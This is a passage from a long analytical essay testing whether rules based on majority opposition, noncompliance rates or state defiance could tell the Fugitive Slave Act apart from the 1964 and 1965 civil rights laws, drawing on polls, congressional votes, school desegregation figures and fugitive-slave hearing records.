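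Kohut reports a more lopsided result from May 1965, when 61% of Southerners thought the government was moving too fast on integration and 21% thought the pace was about right. Elsewhere, about four in ten chose each answer. This is good evidence that most Southerners were unhappy with the pace of federal policy. It is weaker evidence about either law, because the question mentioned neither, and someone can support a law while wishing the government would slow down. Many Americans evidently did, since in March 1965, 34% of the country thought the government was moving too fast on integration but only 16% opposed a voting rights law.

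Gallup found that 49% of white Southerners favoured a law to give Black and white people "an equal opportunity to register and to vote", while 37% opposed it and 14% had no opinion. If Black Southerners, whom these figures exclude, supported the law about as strongly as Black Americans had supported the Civil Rights Act, roughly 58% of all Southern adults were in favour and 30% against. The poll therefore does not support inferring from the violence at Selma, or from the speeches of Southern senators, that most Southerners, or even most white Southerners, opposed the voting rights bill.

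Gallup's question, however, described the law's purpose and left out the methods that Southern politicians attacked. Fascinating Politics' *The Voting Rights Act Debate* (2025) reports that Senator John Tower of Texas said he sympathised with the bill's aim and accepted that the federal government could enforce the constitutional ban on racial discrimination in voting. But he objected to the formula for selecting states, because low turnout might have innocent causes such as one-party politics or bad weather. A Texan who agreed with Tower could have opposed the bill and still honestly told Gallup that he favoured equal opportunity to vote.

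Despite this objection, the available evidence indicates that most Southerners did not oppose the voting rights law. If nearly all Black Southerners supported the bill, more than 62% of white Southerners would have had to oppose it for opponents to be a majority of Southern adults. Even if every undecided white Southerner in Gallup's poll was really an opponent, white opposition would be only 51%. To pass 62%, nearly a quarter of the white Southerners who said they favoured such a law would also have had to reject the actual bill, which is possible but should not be assumed.

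### Votes in Congress

The votes in Congress suggest a much more united South than Gallup's figures do. On the Civil Rights Act, senators from the eleven former Confederate states voted 21 to 1 against, and other senators voted 72 to 6 in favour. Southern representatives voted 94 to 8 against the final bill, and other representatives voted 281 to 32 in favour. A system that used Southern votes in the House to measure Southern opinion would put regional opposition at 92%, compared with the 53% estimated from Gallup's figures.

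The Voting Rights Act passed the Senate by 77 to 19 on 26 May 1965 and the House by 333 to 85 on 9 July. The two chambers then negotiated a common text, which the Senate approved in August by 79 votes to 18, as Papers Past's *New Civil Rights Bill Approved* records. Fascinating Politics counts only seven members from outside the South who voted against the bill both times. Robert Byrd of West Virginia was the only senator among them, but Schwartz includes West Virginia in the South, and by that definition no senator from outside the South voted against the bill both times.

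Byrd was the only non-Southern senator to vote no in May, so the other 18 votes against came from the South, which had 22 senators. More than 80% of the region's senators opposed a bill whose aim 49% of white Southerners supported. Part of the gap must come from the difference between the bill's purpose and its methods, as in Tower's case. Some may also come from who voted in Southern elections, because a senator from Alabama or Mississippi had little reason to fear the anger of Black residents who couldn't vote him out.

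Southern members were less united than in 1964. Fascinating Politics describes how Hale Boggs of Louisiana, a member of the House Democratic leadership, announced his support for the bill. Boggs had opposed nearly every earlier civil rights measure, but he told the House that he could not honestly deny that his state discriminated. Senator George Smathers of Florida voted against the bill in May but for the final text in August. A few Southern Democrats in the House made the same switch.

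A vote can also mislead someone applying the rule. Adam Clayton Powell, who represented Harlem in New York, abstained because he thought the voting rights bill was too weak. Russell Long of Louisiana voted to strengthen the bill with an amendment banning state and local poll taxes outright, then voted against the bill. Someone looking only at the final tally would count Long simply as an opponent and not count Powell at all.

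Using national votes in Congress would make the rule useless for these laws, because a bill becomes law only if most of the members voting in each chamber support it. The rule could then count against a federal statute, however bad, only after most members had come to oppose it.

### A county with two majorities

The choice of reference population matters even more in smaller places. Selma is the seat of Dallas County, Alabama, for which Congressional Quarterly's *Sweeping Voting Rights Bill Proposed in 1965* (1965) published these figures from the 1960 census and from the voting rolls of January 1965:

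| | White | Black | Total | White share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of voting age | 14,400 | 15,115 | 29,515 | 48.8% |
| Registered voters | 9,542 | 335 | 9,877 | 96.6% |

Black residents were a small majority of the adults, but only about 2% of Black adults had registered to vote, compared with about 66% of white adults.

Black residents were applying to register, so apathy does not explain the gap. The registrars took applications on only two days a month. Applicants had to fill in more than 50 blanks, write part of the Constitution from dictation, answer questions about government and constitutional passages, and swear a loyalty oath. Between May 1962 and August 1964, the registrars accepted 945 of 1,232 white applicants (77%) and 93 of 795 Black applicants (12%). In November 1963, during that period, a federal court ordered them to stop discriminating.

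A system checking whether a majority of Dallas County opposed a civil rights law could get different answers depending on whom it counted. A majority of registered voters required only 4,939 people, or 17% of the county's adults. If every white resident had opposed the law and every Black resident had supported it, opposition would have been 97% among registered voters, 49% among adults, and 42% among all residents, 57.6% of whom were Black.

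No pollster published a figure for Dallas County, but Gallup's results allow a rough estimate of opinion there on the Civil Rights Act. If 66% of the county's white people disapproved, the average for white Southerners, then about 6,300 registered voters disapproved, or 64%. White opponents made up a smaller share of all adults, about 9,500 people, or 32%. If Black adults approved at the national rate of 96%, about 61% of all adults in the county approved. On these estimates, most registered voters opposed the Act even though most adults supported it.

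White residents of Dallas County were probably more hostile to the law than the average white Southerner. But even if every white adult there had opposed it, a majority of all adults would have required at least 358 Black opponents as well. If only registered voters were counted, opposition from about half of the white voters would have been enough.

State elections raise the same difficulty. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, had voted against the Civil Rights Act in the Senate. That November he won 59% of the vote in South Carolina and 87% in Mississippi. Congressional Quarterly puts turnout at 38% of voting-age residents in South Carolina and 33% in Mississippi, so only about 22% of voting-age residents in South Carolina and 29% in Mississippi voted for him. Some of them must have done so for reasons other than the Act. But many white opponents of the Act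 stayed at home, so these figures don't show that most adults in either state supported it. Black residents made up about 36% of Mississippi's adults, so a majority of all adults would have opposed the Act if at least 78% of white adults did. That may well have been true, given how white Mississippians voted.

The Voting Rights Act also changed one of the reference populations, registered voters. By the end of 1965, the five Deep South states had registered 160,000 new Black voters, according to NCpedia's *The Voting Rights Act of 1965*. Polls of registered voters in 1964 and 1966 could therefore have shown falling opposition to the civil rights laws even if no one had changed their mind.

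### Whom the pollsters reached

By the 1960s the main polls did include Black respondents. Schwartz reports that non-white people made up about 10% of most national samples, which matched their share of the population. That was adequate for a national total, but much less so for measuring what Black Southerners thought. A national sample of 1,500 would have contained about 150 non-white people, of whom perhaps 85 lived in the South. With 85 respondents, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and more if the interviewers worked in clusters of neighbourhoods, as they usually did. Gallup's 96% approval is a national figure for Black Americans, and applying it to Black Southerners, or to Dallas County, assumes that approval there was similar.

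Some surveys left out the people with the most at stake. In June 1965, while the voting rights bill was before Congress, Harris asked a series of questions about civil rights. According to Just the Social Facts' *The Public, LBJ, and Civil Rights* (2012), Harris interviewed only registered voters, and only 5.5% of them were Black. In Dallas County, a poll using this method to ask whether Black residents should be allowed to register would have drawn its sample from 9,542 white people and 335 Black people. If Harris used the same method for the May poll on the bill, it would explain only a little of the difference from Gallup, because raising the Black share of a sample from 5.5% to 10% adds about two points to national support even if Black and white opinion are 50 points apart.

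Schwartz also found that removing Black respondents from three surveys that asked Southerners whether integration would eventually come changed the results by no more than two points. This doesn't show that removing them would matter as little on questions about approval, since Black and white Southerners could easily agree that integration was coming while disagreeing about whether they wanted it. Black approval of the Civil Rights Act was 72 points higher than white Southern approval. Including Black respondents as a fifth of the Southern sample would raise approval by about 14 points, enough to reduce opposition from two-thirds to a narrow majority.

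Even a better sample could not guarantee frank answers. In 1965 a Black farm worker in Alabama could lose his job or home for trying to register to vote, so he had reason to be careful with a stranger who came to his door asking about civil rights. If fear affected people's answers, the polls probably understated Black Southerners' support for the two laws.

### Northern opinion and the Fugitive Slave Act

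Nobody conducted opinion polls in 1850. The closest substitutes are votes in Congress, elections and the judgements of historians who have read the newspapers, petitions and letters of the period.

The Senate voted 27 to 12 to advance the Fugitive Slave Act on 23 August 1850. All 12 opponents came from free states, as did three of the supporters. The other 15 free-state senators did not vote. Opposition was therefore 80% among the Northern senators who voted, but 40% among all 30 Northern senators. Some of the 15 were probably content to let the bill pass without putting their names to it. Anyone measuring opposition has to decide how to count them, as a pollster does with respondents who have no opinion.

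The House passed the bill in September by 109 to 76. About 30 Northern representatives, most of them Democrats, voted for it, but about seven in ten of the Northerners who voted opposed it. A system that judged a region's position by its members' votes would conclude that the North opposed this law, just as it would conclude that the South opposed the civil rights laws of the 1960s.

Northern voters were less hostile to the Act two years later. In the presidential election of 1852, both main parties, the Democrats and the Whigs, accepted the Act in their platforms. John P. Hale, the candidate of the small antislavery Free Soil Party, demanded its repeal and won about 5% of the national vote, down from about 10% for the party's candidate in 1848. In August 1852 Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts moved to repeal the Act and lost 47 to 4.

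These results are evidence against the belief that the North was united in demanding repeal, but they don't prove that most Northerners liked the law. Many detested it and voted for a main party anyway, because of tariffs, immigration, habit or fear that reopening the question would break up the Union. In the autumn of 1850 Northerners held mass meetings to denounce the Act, and New York merchants organised others to defend the wider compromise that included it.

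Stanley Campbell, in *The Slave Catchers* (1970), concluded that most Northerners acquiesced in the Act, though many disliked it, and that a minority actively opposed it. R. J. M. Blackett, in *The Captive's Quest for Freedom* (2018), gives more attention to Black communities and their allies, and so to places where resistance was well organised. The two accounts are compatible, because Boston or Syracuse could resist with determination while most Northern towns acquiesced. However, the rule is hard to apply to Campbell's finding, because it depends on what people opposed and "acquiesced" describes what they put up with.

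Opinion hardened after 1854, when Congress passed the Kansas–Nebraska Act, which allowed slavery in western territories where an earlier compromise had banned it. Northern Democrats lost 66 of their 91 House seats that autumn. Even then, a vote against the Democrats was not clearly a vote against the Fugitive Slave Act. In 1859 Abraham Lincoln warned Salmon Chase, the governor of Ohio, that demanding the act's repeal could wreck the next Republican national convention. Lincoln had good reason to understand Northern opinion, and he evidently doubted that repeal was a safe majority position. The Republicans left the demand out of their 1860 platform, and Lincoln won a majority of the free-state vote.

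This evidence leaves out the people the Act was designed to catch. The 1850 census counted 3.2 million enslaved people in a population of 23.2 million. They could not vote, petition Congress with any hope of an answer, or tell a newspaper what they thought. Each still counted as three-fifths of a person in apportioning House seats, which gave the slave states about 20 more seats than their free population alone would have, and the men who filled those seats voted for the Act.

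Counting enslaved people lowers the share of Northerners who would have had to oppose the Act for a national majority to be against it. Suppose every free Southerner supported the Act. If only free people are counted, about 74% of the free states' 13.4 million residents would have had to oppose it. If enslaved people are also counted, and are assumed to have opposed a law for hunting down those who escaped, the share falls to about 62%. No surviving evidence is precise enough to show whether Northern opposition was above or below 62%.

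The case for majority opposition in South Carolina and Mississippi does not depend on Northern opinion. Enslaved people were about 58% of South Carolina's population and 51% of Mississippi's. If they opposed the Act, so did a majority of each state's residents, while the states' senators and representatives supported it. As in Dallas County over a century later, a minority of residents held local power.

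### What the majority rule returns

The table covers the populations for which there is some evidence. Percentages are shares opposed, and estimates combine Gallup's results with population figures.

| Population counted | Civil Rights Act | Voting Rights Act | Fugitive Slave Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nation | Full weight (31%) | Full weight (16%) | Unknown; full weight if elections are the guide |
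| The resisting region, all adults | Discounted, narrowly (estimate 53%) | Full weight (estimate 30%) | Unknown; full weight before 1854 if elections are the guide |
| White people in the resisting region | Discounted (66%) | Full weight (37%) | Unknown |
| Votes cast by the region's senators | Discounted (95%) | Discounted (over 80%) | Discounted (80%) |
| A single state | Mississippi: probably discounted | No state poll | South Carolina: discounted if enslaved people count |
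| Dallas County, registered voters | Discounted (estimate 64%) | Full weight at the regional average (estimate 36%) | Not applicable |
| Dallas County, all adults | Full weight (estimate 32–34%) | Full weight (estimate 18–20%) | Not applicable |

A system that counts national opposition correctly leaves the civil rights laws at full weight, but on the electoral evidence it also leaves the Fugitive Slave Act at full weight, which is a false negative. Counting all adults in the resisting region is worse, since it probably discounts the Civil Rights Act and still leaves the Fugitive Slave Act at full weight. Counting the votes of regional senators does discount the Fugitive Slave Act, but it also discounts both civil rights laws. The method most likely to get all three laws right is to count the whole nation, including enslaved people, and it works only if more than about 62% of Northerners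 opposed the Fugitive Slave Act. It also requires the designer to decide that enslaved people should be counted, which Congress and most voters of 1850 rejected. Whether exclusion from voting should change the weights is a separate question from how many people opposed each law.

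## Rates of noncompliance under the three statutes

People who dislike a law may obey it anyway. In Gallup's September 1964 poll, two-thirds of white Southerners disapproved of the Civil Rights Act, yet many hotels and restaurants in the region's larger cities had already begun serving Black customers. The noncompliance version of the rule is based on conduct rather than opinion, and its result for all three statutes depends heavily on the total with which a system compares violations.

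### Hotels and restaurants

Some Southern businesses desegregated before Congress required it. A National Park Service history of segregated accommodations describes how mass marches in Greensboro, North Carolina, persuaded local leaders in 1963 to list fifty restaurants, motels and theatres that would admit Black customers. Business and civic leaders in Columbia, Dallas and Memphis negotiated quieter agreements. But in Tampa most hotels and restaurants waited for the Act, and public accommodations in Jackson, Mississippi, stayed segregated until it passed.

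Competition alone would probably not have ended the practice. In *The Evolution of Access to Public Accommodations in the United States*, Cook, Jones and colleagues used the Green Books, travel guides that listed businesses willing to serve Black motorists between 1936 and 1966. They reasoned that owners would have less to fear from admitting Black customers in counties that had lost more white men in the Second World War. They found that 10% more white casualties increased the number of welcoming businesses by only 0.65%. At that rate, they calculate, it would have taken several world wars for even a quarter of businesses in an area to stop discriminating.

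Nine months after Johnson signed the Act, Congressional Quarterly's *Enforcement of 1964 Civil Rights Act* (1965) reported that many public accommodations, especially large ones in larger cities, had opened to Black customers at once. It listed Birmingham, Montgomery, Savannah and Jackson among the places with early compliance. Burke Marshall, head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, told Time's *The South at Summer's End* that he knew of no major Southern city without "substantial compliance". He had an interest in saying so, since owners who believed that everyone else was complying had less reason to hold out, but Congressional Quarterly also reported substantial compliance. A system using the majority opposition version would have counted Senators Richard Russell of Georgia and Allen Ellender of Louisiana against the Act, because both had fought hard against the bill. But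 they then urged local communities to obey it, and administration officials gave them some of the credit for compliance.

Compliance was much worse outside the city centres. Small establishments in working-class districts often turned Black customers away, and some owners declared their restaurants private clubs. Discrimination hardly diminished in rural areas.

These accounts don't give the share of businesses that disobeyed, and complaints are a poor way to estimate it. By March 1965 the Justice Department had received between 600 and 700 complaints under Title II and had brought or joined about 15 suits. Congressional Quarterly put the number of public accommodations in the country in the hundreds of thousands. If Title II covered 300,000 of them and 650 complaints each named a different business, the noncompliance rate would be about 0.2%. That is implausibly low, because much of the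 rural South had barely changed at the time.

The figure is low because a violation usually came to light only if a Black customer tested the business and then complained. Congressional Quarterly noted that Black travellers were more willing to enter a formerly whites-only business than local Black residents, who could suffer reprisals long afterwards. If Black residents knew that a café would refuse them and none tried to eat there, it would have no recorded refusals.

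Two businesses openly challenged Title II. The Heart of Atlanta Motel had 216 rooms, drew about three-quarters of its guests from other states, and refused to rent to Black travellers. Its owner sued almost as soon as Johnson signed the Act, arguing that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce. In Katzenbach v. McClung, the owners of Ollie's Barbecue in Birmingham had a better argument, because their customers were mostly local. They sold takeaway food to Black customers but would not seat them. The restaurant had bought about $70,000 worth of meat in a year from a supplier who got it from outside Alabama, and the government relied on that link to interstate commerce.

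The Supreme Court ruled against both businesses unanimously on 14 December 1964. In the restaurant's case, it reasoned that even if one restaurant's discrimination had a trivial effect, discrimination by many such restaurants together reduced the food sold across state lines and discouraged Black people from travelling. A lower federal court had earlier accepted the restaurant's argument, so the McClungs had a judgment in their favour for a few months. A system would have to classify refusing service in those months as either disobedience or a lawful test of a statute whose validity was still in dispute.

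### Schools

School desegregation was much slower, and officials recorded it more carefully. Congressional Quarterly published figures for the eleven former Confederate states in the autumn of 1964, before Title VI had taken effect in schools. Of the 2,220 districts with both Black and white pupils, 604 (27%) had desegregated at least in policy. Those districts enrolled 46% of the region's Black pupils. But only 63,850 of the region's almost three million Black pupils (about 2%), including 58 in Mississippi, went to school with white children.

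The Supreme Court had declared school segregation unconstitutional ten years earlier, in Brown v. Board of Education. A system could have put noncompliance with that decision at 73% if it counted districts, 54% if it counted pupils in those districts, or 98% if it counted whether pupils shared a school with white children.

The table tracks the third measure for the same eleven states. The figures up to 1966–67 come from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Southern School Desegregation, 1966-67* (1967), and the later ones are rounded from federal surveys.

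| School year | Black pupils in schools with any white pupils | Black pupils in majority-white schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–63 | Under 1% | |
| 1963–64 | Just over 1% | |
| 1964–65 | 2.25% | |
| 1965–66 | 6.0% or 7.5% | |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% | |
| 1968–69 | About 32% | About 18% |
| 1970–71 | Over 80% | About 39% |
| 1972–73 | Over 90% | About 45% |

The two figures for 1965–66 come from different counts. A reporting service used local correspondents, while the federal Office of Education sampled districts by telephone. Their figures for Alabama were 0.43% and 5.3%, a twelvefold difference. The 1966–67 figure is also an Office of Education estimate, and strictly it counts pupils in schools that were not entirely Black.

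That measure can change greatly when only a few pupils leave a school. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights described a school in Wilmington, Delaware, with 533 Black pupils and three white ones. If those three had left, all 533 would have been counted as segregated. For this reason, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Percentage of African Americans Attending Public Schools at Increasing Levels of Isolation* (1971) used several thresholds, including schools where at least 80% or 90% of pupils belonged to minorities.

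Federal money was one reason for the rise after 1965. Title VI let agencies cut off funds, and in 1965 Congress greatly increased federal aid to schools. Of 46 Southern and border districts that gave the commission figures, 17 got at least a fifth of their money from federal sources. *Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2010) found that districts with more federal money at stake were more likely to desegregate just enough to keep their grants, and the minimum the department required for that was far less than integration.

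Most districts met that minimum with "freedom of choice" plans, which let each family choose a school every year. The plans relied on Black parents to begin desegregation by choosing white schools, and some families who did so met violence or lost their livelihoods. In New Kent County, Virginia, no white child chose the Black school in three years, and 85% of Black children still attended it in 1967. The school board could say that it had granted every choice, so measuring noncompliance by refused transfers would give New Kent a rate of zero.

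Judges eventually rejected that way of measuring compliance. In a 1966 appeals court opinion, Judge John Minor Wisdom pointed out that that year's high school graduates had not yet entered first grade when the Supreme Court decided Brown. His court gave weight to the federal guidelines and asked whether a desegregation plan worked. The Supreme Court took the same approach in Green v. County School Board of New Kent County (1968), which required plans that promised to work immediately. In Alexander v. Holmes County (1969) it told districts to end dual systems "at once", and in Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg (1971) it allowed judges to order busing. The largest changes in the table follow Green and Alexander.

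Even then, officials could choose a measure that made compliance look high. In December 1970 the department's secretary, Elliot Richardson, announced that only 76 of 2,700 Southern school systems had failed to carry out desegregation plans and that 90.5% of the region's Black children attended "desegregated systems". *The Status of School Desegregation in the South 1970* (1970), a report critical of federal policy, objected that these figures wrongly implied that desegregation was almost complete. A child in an all-Black school counted as attending a desegregated system if the district had carried out its plan. Noncompliance was about 3% by Richardson's count of districts, but about 61% when measured by the share of Black children who did not attend majority-white schools.

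That second standard is stricter than the Act's. Title IV defined desegregation as assigning pupils without regard to race, not assigning them to overcome racial imbalance. In a district where 70% of all pupils were Black, a perfectly even distribution would have put no child in a majority-white school. Some of the 61% therefore reflects where people lived and the racial makeup of those places, and the fair figure for noncompliance in 1970 lies between the two.

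### Employment

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received almost 9,000 charges in its first year, but that is a poor measure of how many employers broke Title VII. A rejected applicant seldom learns who got the job or why. Some mills also discriminated without rejecting anyone, because Black workers knew they wouldn't be hired and applied elsewhere.

In *Determining the Impact of Federal Antidiscrimination Policy on the Economic Status of Blacks*, Heckman and Payner (1989) studied manufacturing in South Carolina, where textile mills had kept Black workers out of most jobs for half a century. Black employment in the mills rose sharply from 1965. A labour shortage may have helped, but Heckman and Payner concluded that it could not explain the whole change and that federal policy probably contributed. The rise is evidence that many mills had been excluding qualified people, but it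 doesn't show how many continued to do so.

Researchers can now estimate the rate more directly with fictitious applications. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to more than 100 large companies, randomly assigning distinctively Black or white names. Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names, a gap of two percentage points, or about 8% of the contacts that the Black applicants would otherwise have received. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. An audit of this kind includes violations that applicants would not have noticed, but there is no such audit for South Carolina in 1965.

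### Voter registration and vote dilution

The Voting Rights Act produced faster results. *Political Participation*, a 1968 federal report, estimated the share of voting-age Black residents who had registered.

| State | Before the Act | 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% |
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% |
| Georgia | 27.4% | 52.6% |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| South Carolina | 37.3% | 51.2% |
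| Virginia | 38.3% | 55.6% |
| North Carolina | 46.8% | 51.3% |

The figures are rough, because some states did not record voters' race and the rolls still included people who had died or moved. They also measure participation, which isn't the same as compliance. If an adult never applied to register, that isn't evidence that an official broke the law, and in every state some white adults were unregistered too. One possible correction is to compare Black and white registration. In Mississippi the gap fell from about 63 percentage points to a little over 30. It would have fallen further, but white registration also rose, from about 70% to about 90%. A legal drive to register white voters would therefore make Mississippi's officials look less compliant on this measure.

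The Act didn't depend entirely on those officials. By the end of 1967 the Attorney General had sent federal examiners to about 60 counties, where they had registered about 150,000 Black voters. Dallas County, which had 335 Black registered voters in January 1965, was among the first, and by the following spring several thousand more had registered. Across the covered states, however, the examiners accounted for well under half of the increase in Black registration. Local registrars enrolled most of the others, and some no doubt did so to keep examiners out.

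This makes registration an awkward measure of compliance. If a registrar shuts his office and an examiner enrols 5,000 people instead, registration rises because the registrar refused to do his job. Counting that rise as compliance would credit him with the examiner's work.

As blocking registration became harder, some governments reduced the effect of Black votes. Suppose a county has five commissioners, 40% of its voters are Black, and people vote along racial lines. If each commissioner represents a district, Black voters may be a majority in two districts and elect two commissioners. If the whole county votes on every seat, the white majority can win all five, even if every Black resident registers and votes. This is called *vote dilution*. Governments could also dilute votes by redrawing districts or annexing white suburbs. In 1966, Mississippi's legislature allowed counties to switch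 to countywide elections.

Preclearance should have caught such changes, but covered governments submitted only a few hundred before 1970. In Allen v. State Board of Elections (1969) the Supreme Court held that preclearance applied to changes like Mississippi's, and in 1971 alone covered governments submitted more than a thousand. Nobody knows how many changes they had made without submitting them, so the earlier rate of noncompliance can't be calculated.

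Recent research measures the effects of federal oversight more reliably than it measures disobedience. Bernini, Facchini and Testa (2023), in *Race, Representation, and Local Governments in the US South*, collected data on Black officeholders in the Deep South from 1962 to 1980. They found that the Voting Rights Act increased Black representation in local government, including on the powerful county commissions in covered counties where voters elected commissioners by district. Ang (2019), in *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?*, found that federal oversight raised long-run turnout by 4 to 8 percentage points. Both results imply that some of the governments under oversight would have behaved worse without it, but neither measures how many broke the law.

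### Hearings under the Fugitive Slave Act

By the most familiar measure, federal officers enforced the Fugitive Slave Act rather well. Campbell collected 332 cases from the decade after it passed. According to the House Divided Project's *Stanley Campbell*, in his figures federal officers sent 157 of the 191 people who came before them (82%) back to slavery. Campbell concluded that the officers had enforced the law faithfully, and for decades many leading historians of the period agreed.

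Wingert (2023) counted the cases again in *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*. Campbell, working from microfilm, had sometimes counted one arrest twice because two newspapers described it differently. He had also mistaken some state and local court hearings for federal ones, and some kidnappings for official returns. Wingert searched digitised newspapers for the slaveholders' surnames to find duplicates, and checked court records. He counted 135 people, of whom federal authorities returned 107, or 79%. His total was almost a third lower than Campbell's, but the rate of return was only three percentage points lower.

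Wingert accepts that the rate was high but disputes what Campbell inferred from it. Congress designed a summary hearing in which a slaveholder could prove his claim in a few hours. But two-thirds of the accused had lawyers, although the Act did not require commissioners to hear them, and Black witnesses testified in at least a tenth of the hearings. In Indianapolis in 1853, Commissioner William Sullivan gave John Freeman's lawyers nine weeks to prepare, over the claimant's furious objections, and then released Freeman.

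These hearings could cost a slaveholder nearly as much as he stood to recover. One Virginian spent $1,450 getting two people back from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and then sold them for $1,500. Senator James Mason, who had introduced the bill, complained that enforcing a claim cost a slaveholder the full price of the slave.

The outcome of a hearing does not reliably show whether the commissioner followed the Act. Freeman was a free man, so releasing him was correct under the law, yet his case lowers the rate of return. In Philadelphia in 1854, Commissioner Edward Ingraham accepted a sworn statement from Henry Massey, whom the Act barred from testifying, and then sent Massey back to slavery. Counting every return as compliance would miss Ingraham's violation.

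### Cases that never reached a hearing

The rate of return also leaves out officers who refused to start a case. In September 1850, Commissioner Samuel Watson of Detroit turned away a Tennessee slaveholder, first claiming private business and then admitting that issuing a warrant would lose him money and hurt his reputation. In 1854, Commissioner Phineas Wilcox of Columbus, Ohio, told two Kentuckians to seize the people they claimed without his help, then locked his office and rode out of town. He later resigned. Samuel Carpenter of Cincinnati announced that he would keep his post but issue no warrants. None of these refusals led to a hearing, so none lowered the rate.

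Mason had wanted one to three commissioners in every Northern county, but only about forty handled any fugitive cases during the decade. Wingert found that four of them were responsible for half of all the returns. Most cases were in a few towns near the border with the slave states, and Wingert thinks the Act was almost unenforced elsewhere. The national rate of 79% therefore mainly describes the cases handled by the few commissioners who were willing to do the work.

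Resistance can even raise the rate at which commissioners return accused people to slavery. Suppose slaveholders bring 100 claims, 50 with strong evidence and 50 with weak evidence. If the commissioner returns 90% of the accused in the strong cases and half in the weak ones, he returns 70 people, a rate of 70%. Now suppose lawyers and delays make hearings so expensive that slaveholders with weak evidence don't bring claims. The commissioner then returns 45 of 50 people, so the rate rises to 90% while the number of people sent back to slavery falls by more than a third.

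Something like this probably happened, but it is hard to say on what scale. Senator Solon Borland of Arkansas complained that slaveholders had pursued very few of the many fugitives in the free states, and he blamed the expense, delay and danger. Wingert agrees but acknowledges that nobody can count the slaveholders who stayed home because they had read about costly hearings. Many would have stayed home anyway, because a planter in Georgia often had no idea where a person had gone, and a journey north was expensive even if every official there was helpful. The stories of Watson and Wilcox are good evidence that some officers evaded the Act, but they can't show what share of the missing cases was due to resistance.

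Prosecutions of people who helped fugitives are no more informative. Federal courts convicted about eleven abolitionists during the decade, and most of them served between 10 and 30 days. In Indiana, jurors agreed to convict Benjamin Waterhouse only if the judge cancelled his $50 fine and sentenced him to one hour, which he served in the courtroom. Convictions were probably rare because prosecutors dropped cases, expecting juries to sympathise with the accused, rather than because few people broke the law.

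### The total changes the verdict

Historians estimate that 1,000 to 3,000 people escaped to the Northern states each year, or 10,000 to 30,000 over the decade. Wingert's 107 returns are 0.4% to 1.1% of that total. One could cite the same 107 returns to claim either that the Act succeeded in nearly four out of five cases or that it failed about 99% of the time.

Both figures are accurate, but neither measures disobedience exactly. The Act required nothing of a commissioner until a slaveholder made a claim, so an escape that no one pursued was not a Northerner's violation. Wingert leaves out people whom slaveholders lawfully seized without a hearing. The escape total is a better measure of whether the Act did what slaveholders wanted. Campbell conceded that the Act returned only a small percentage of those who escaped, but he attributed this to the decline of slavery and to Northern opinion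 rather than to weak enforcement.

A defender of the noncompliance version might compare all three laws by the share of cases in which a person who owed a duty failed to perform it. This measure is closest to the definition of noncompliance, but people often avoided making a claim when they expected a refusal. Slaveholders gave up on pursuing fugitives, Black diners stayed away from white cafés, and parents kept their children in Black schools. When resistance is effective enough, people stop asking for what the law entitles them to, and the recorded rate of noncompliance falls.

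Another possible measure of compliance is the share of a law's intended beneficiaries who received its benefit. It includes people who never sought the benefit, and it can at least be estimated for parts of all three laws. Slaveholders recovered at most about 1% of fugitives through federal hearings. In the second school year under Title VI, about 17% of Black pupils in the South attended a school that was not all Black. In Mississippi, Black voter registration reached about 60% within two or three years of the Voting Rights Act. But this measure counts every failure to receive the benefit as disobedience, whether the cause was a hostile official, a long journey, a housing pattern or a lack of interest in voting.

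The next table shows what the rule would do if it discounted a law whenever noncompliance exceeded 50%.

| Law and date | What a system counts as noncompliance | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act, accommodations, 1965 | Businesses named in complaints, assuming 300,000 covered | 0.2% | Full weight |
| Civil Rights Act, schools, 1966–67 | Black pupils in all-Black schools | 83% | Discounted |
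| Civil Rights Act, schools, 1970 | School systems that had not carried out a plan | 3% | Full weight |
| Civil Rights Act, schools, 1970 | Black pupils outside majority-white schools | About 61% | Discounted |
| Voting Rights Act, Mississippi, 1967 | Black adults who had not registered | 40% | Full weight |
| Fugitive Slave Act, 1850–60 | People in federal cases whom officers did not return | 21% | Full weight |
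| Fugitive Slave Act, 1850–60 | Escapes that did not end in a federal return | About 99% | Discounted |

On some of these measures, Americans obeyed the Fugitive Slave Act much better than the law on school desegregation. A system that measured noncompliance by federal hearings in the 1850s and by the schools Black children attended in 1966 would find rates of 21% for the Fugitive Slave Act and 83% for school desegregation. It would wrongly discount the Civil Rights Act and wrongly leave the Fugitive Slave Act at full weight. If it counted beneficiaries in every case, it would correctly discount the Fugitive Slave Act but still wrongly discount the school provisions.

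On the hearings measure, any threshold low enough to discount the Fugitive Slave Act at 21% would also discount the school provisions at 83%. On the beneficiaries measure, a threshold between 83% and 99% would separate the two laws in 1966–67. But in 1964–65, the school year that began just after the Civil Rights Act passed, about 98% of the South's Black pupils had no white schoolmates, so the threshold would have had to fall between 98% and 99%, and the estimates of escapes are not precise enough to place it there. A designer could get the right answers by counting escapes for the Fugitive Slave Act and school systems with completed plans for the Civil Rights Act, but would have no reason to choose those two totals without already knowing which law was unjust.

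## Defiance by state governments

Official defiance is easier to observe than private noncompliance. Legislatures publish their resolutions and courts publish their opinions, so a system doesn't need to estimate how many cafés turned people away or how many slaveholders stayed at home. Governments also usually give reasons for refusing to cooperate, and a designer could sort acts of defiance by those reasons.

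### The campaign against Brown

The phrase "massive resistance" first named a campaign against Brown v. Board of Education, the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against school segregation, though writers often use it for all Southern opposition to civil rights. Teaching American History's *Southern Manifesto* recounts that Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia called for "massive resistance to this order" in February 1956. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 more than eight years later.

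In March 1956, 82 representatives and 19 senators signed a protest against Brown. They made up about a fifth of Congress, and all came from former Confederate states, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Southern Manifesto of 1956*. The *Southern Manifesto* accused the Court of encroaching on rights that the Constitution reserved to the states, and praised states that intended to resist integration "by any lawful means". Individual members of Congress signed it, rather than a state or local government, so it would not itself count as official defiance.

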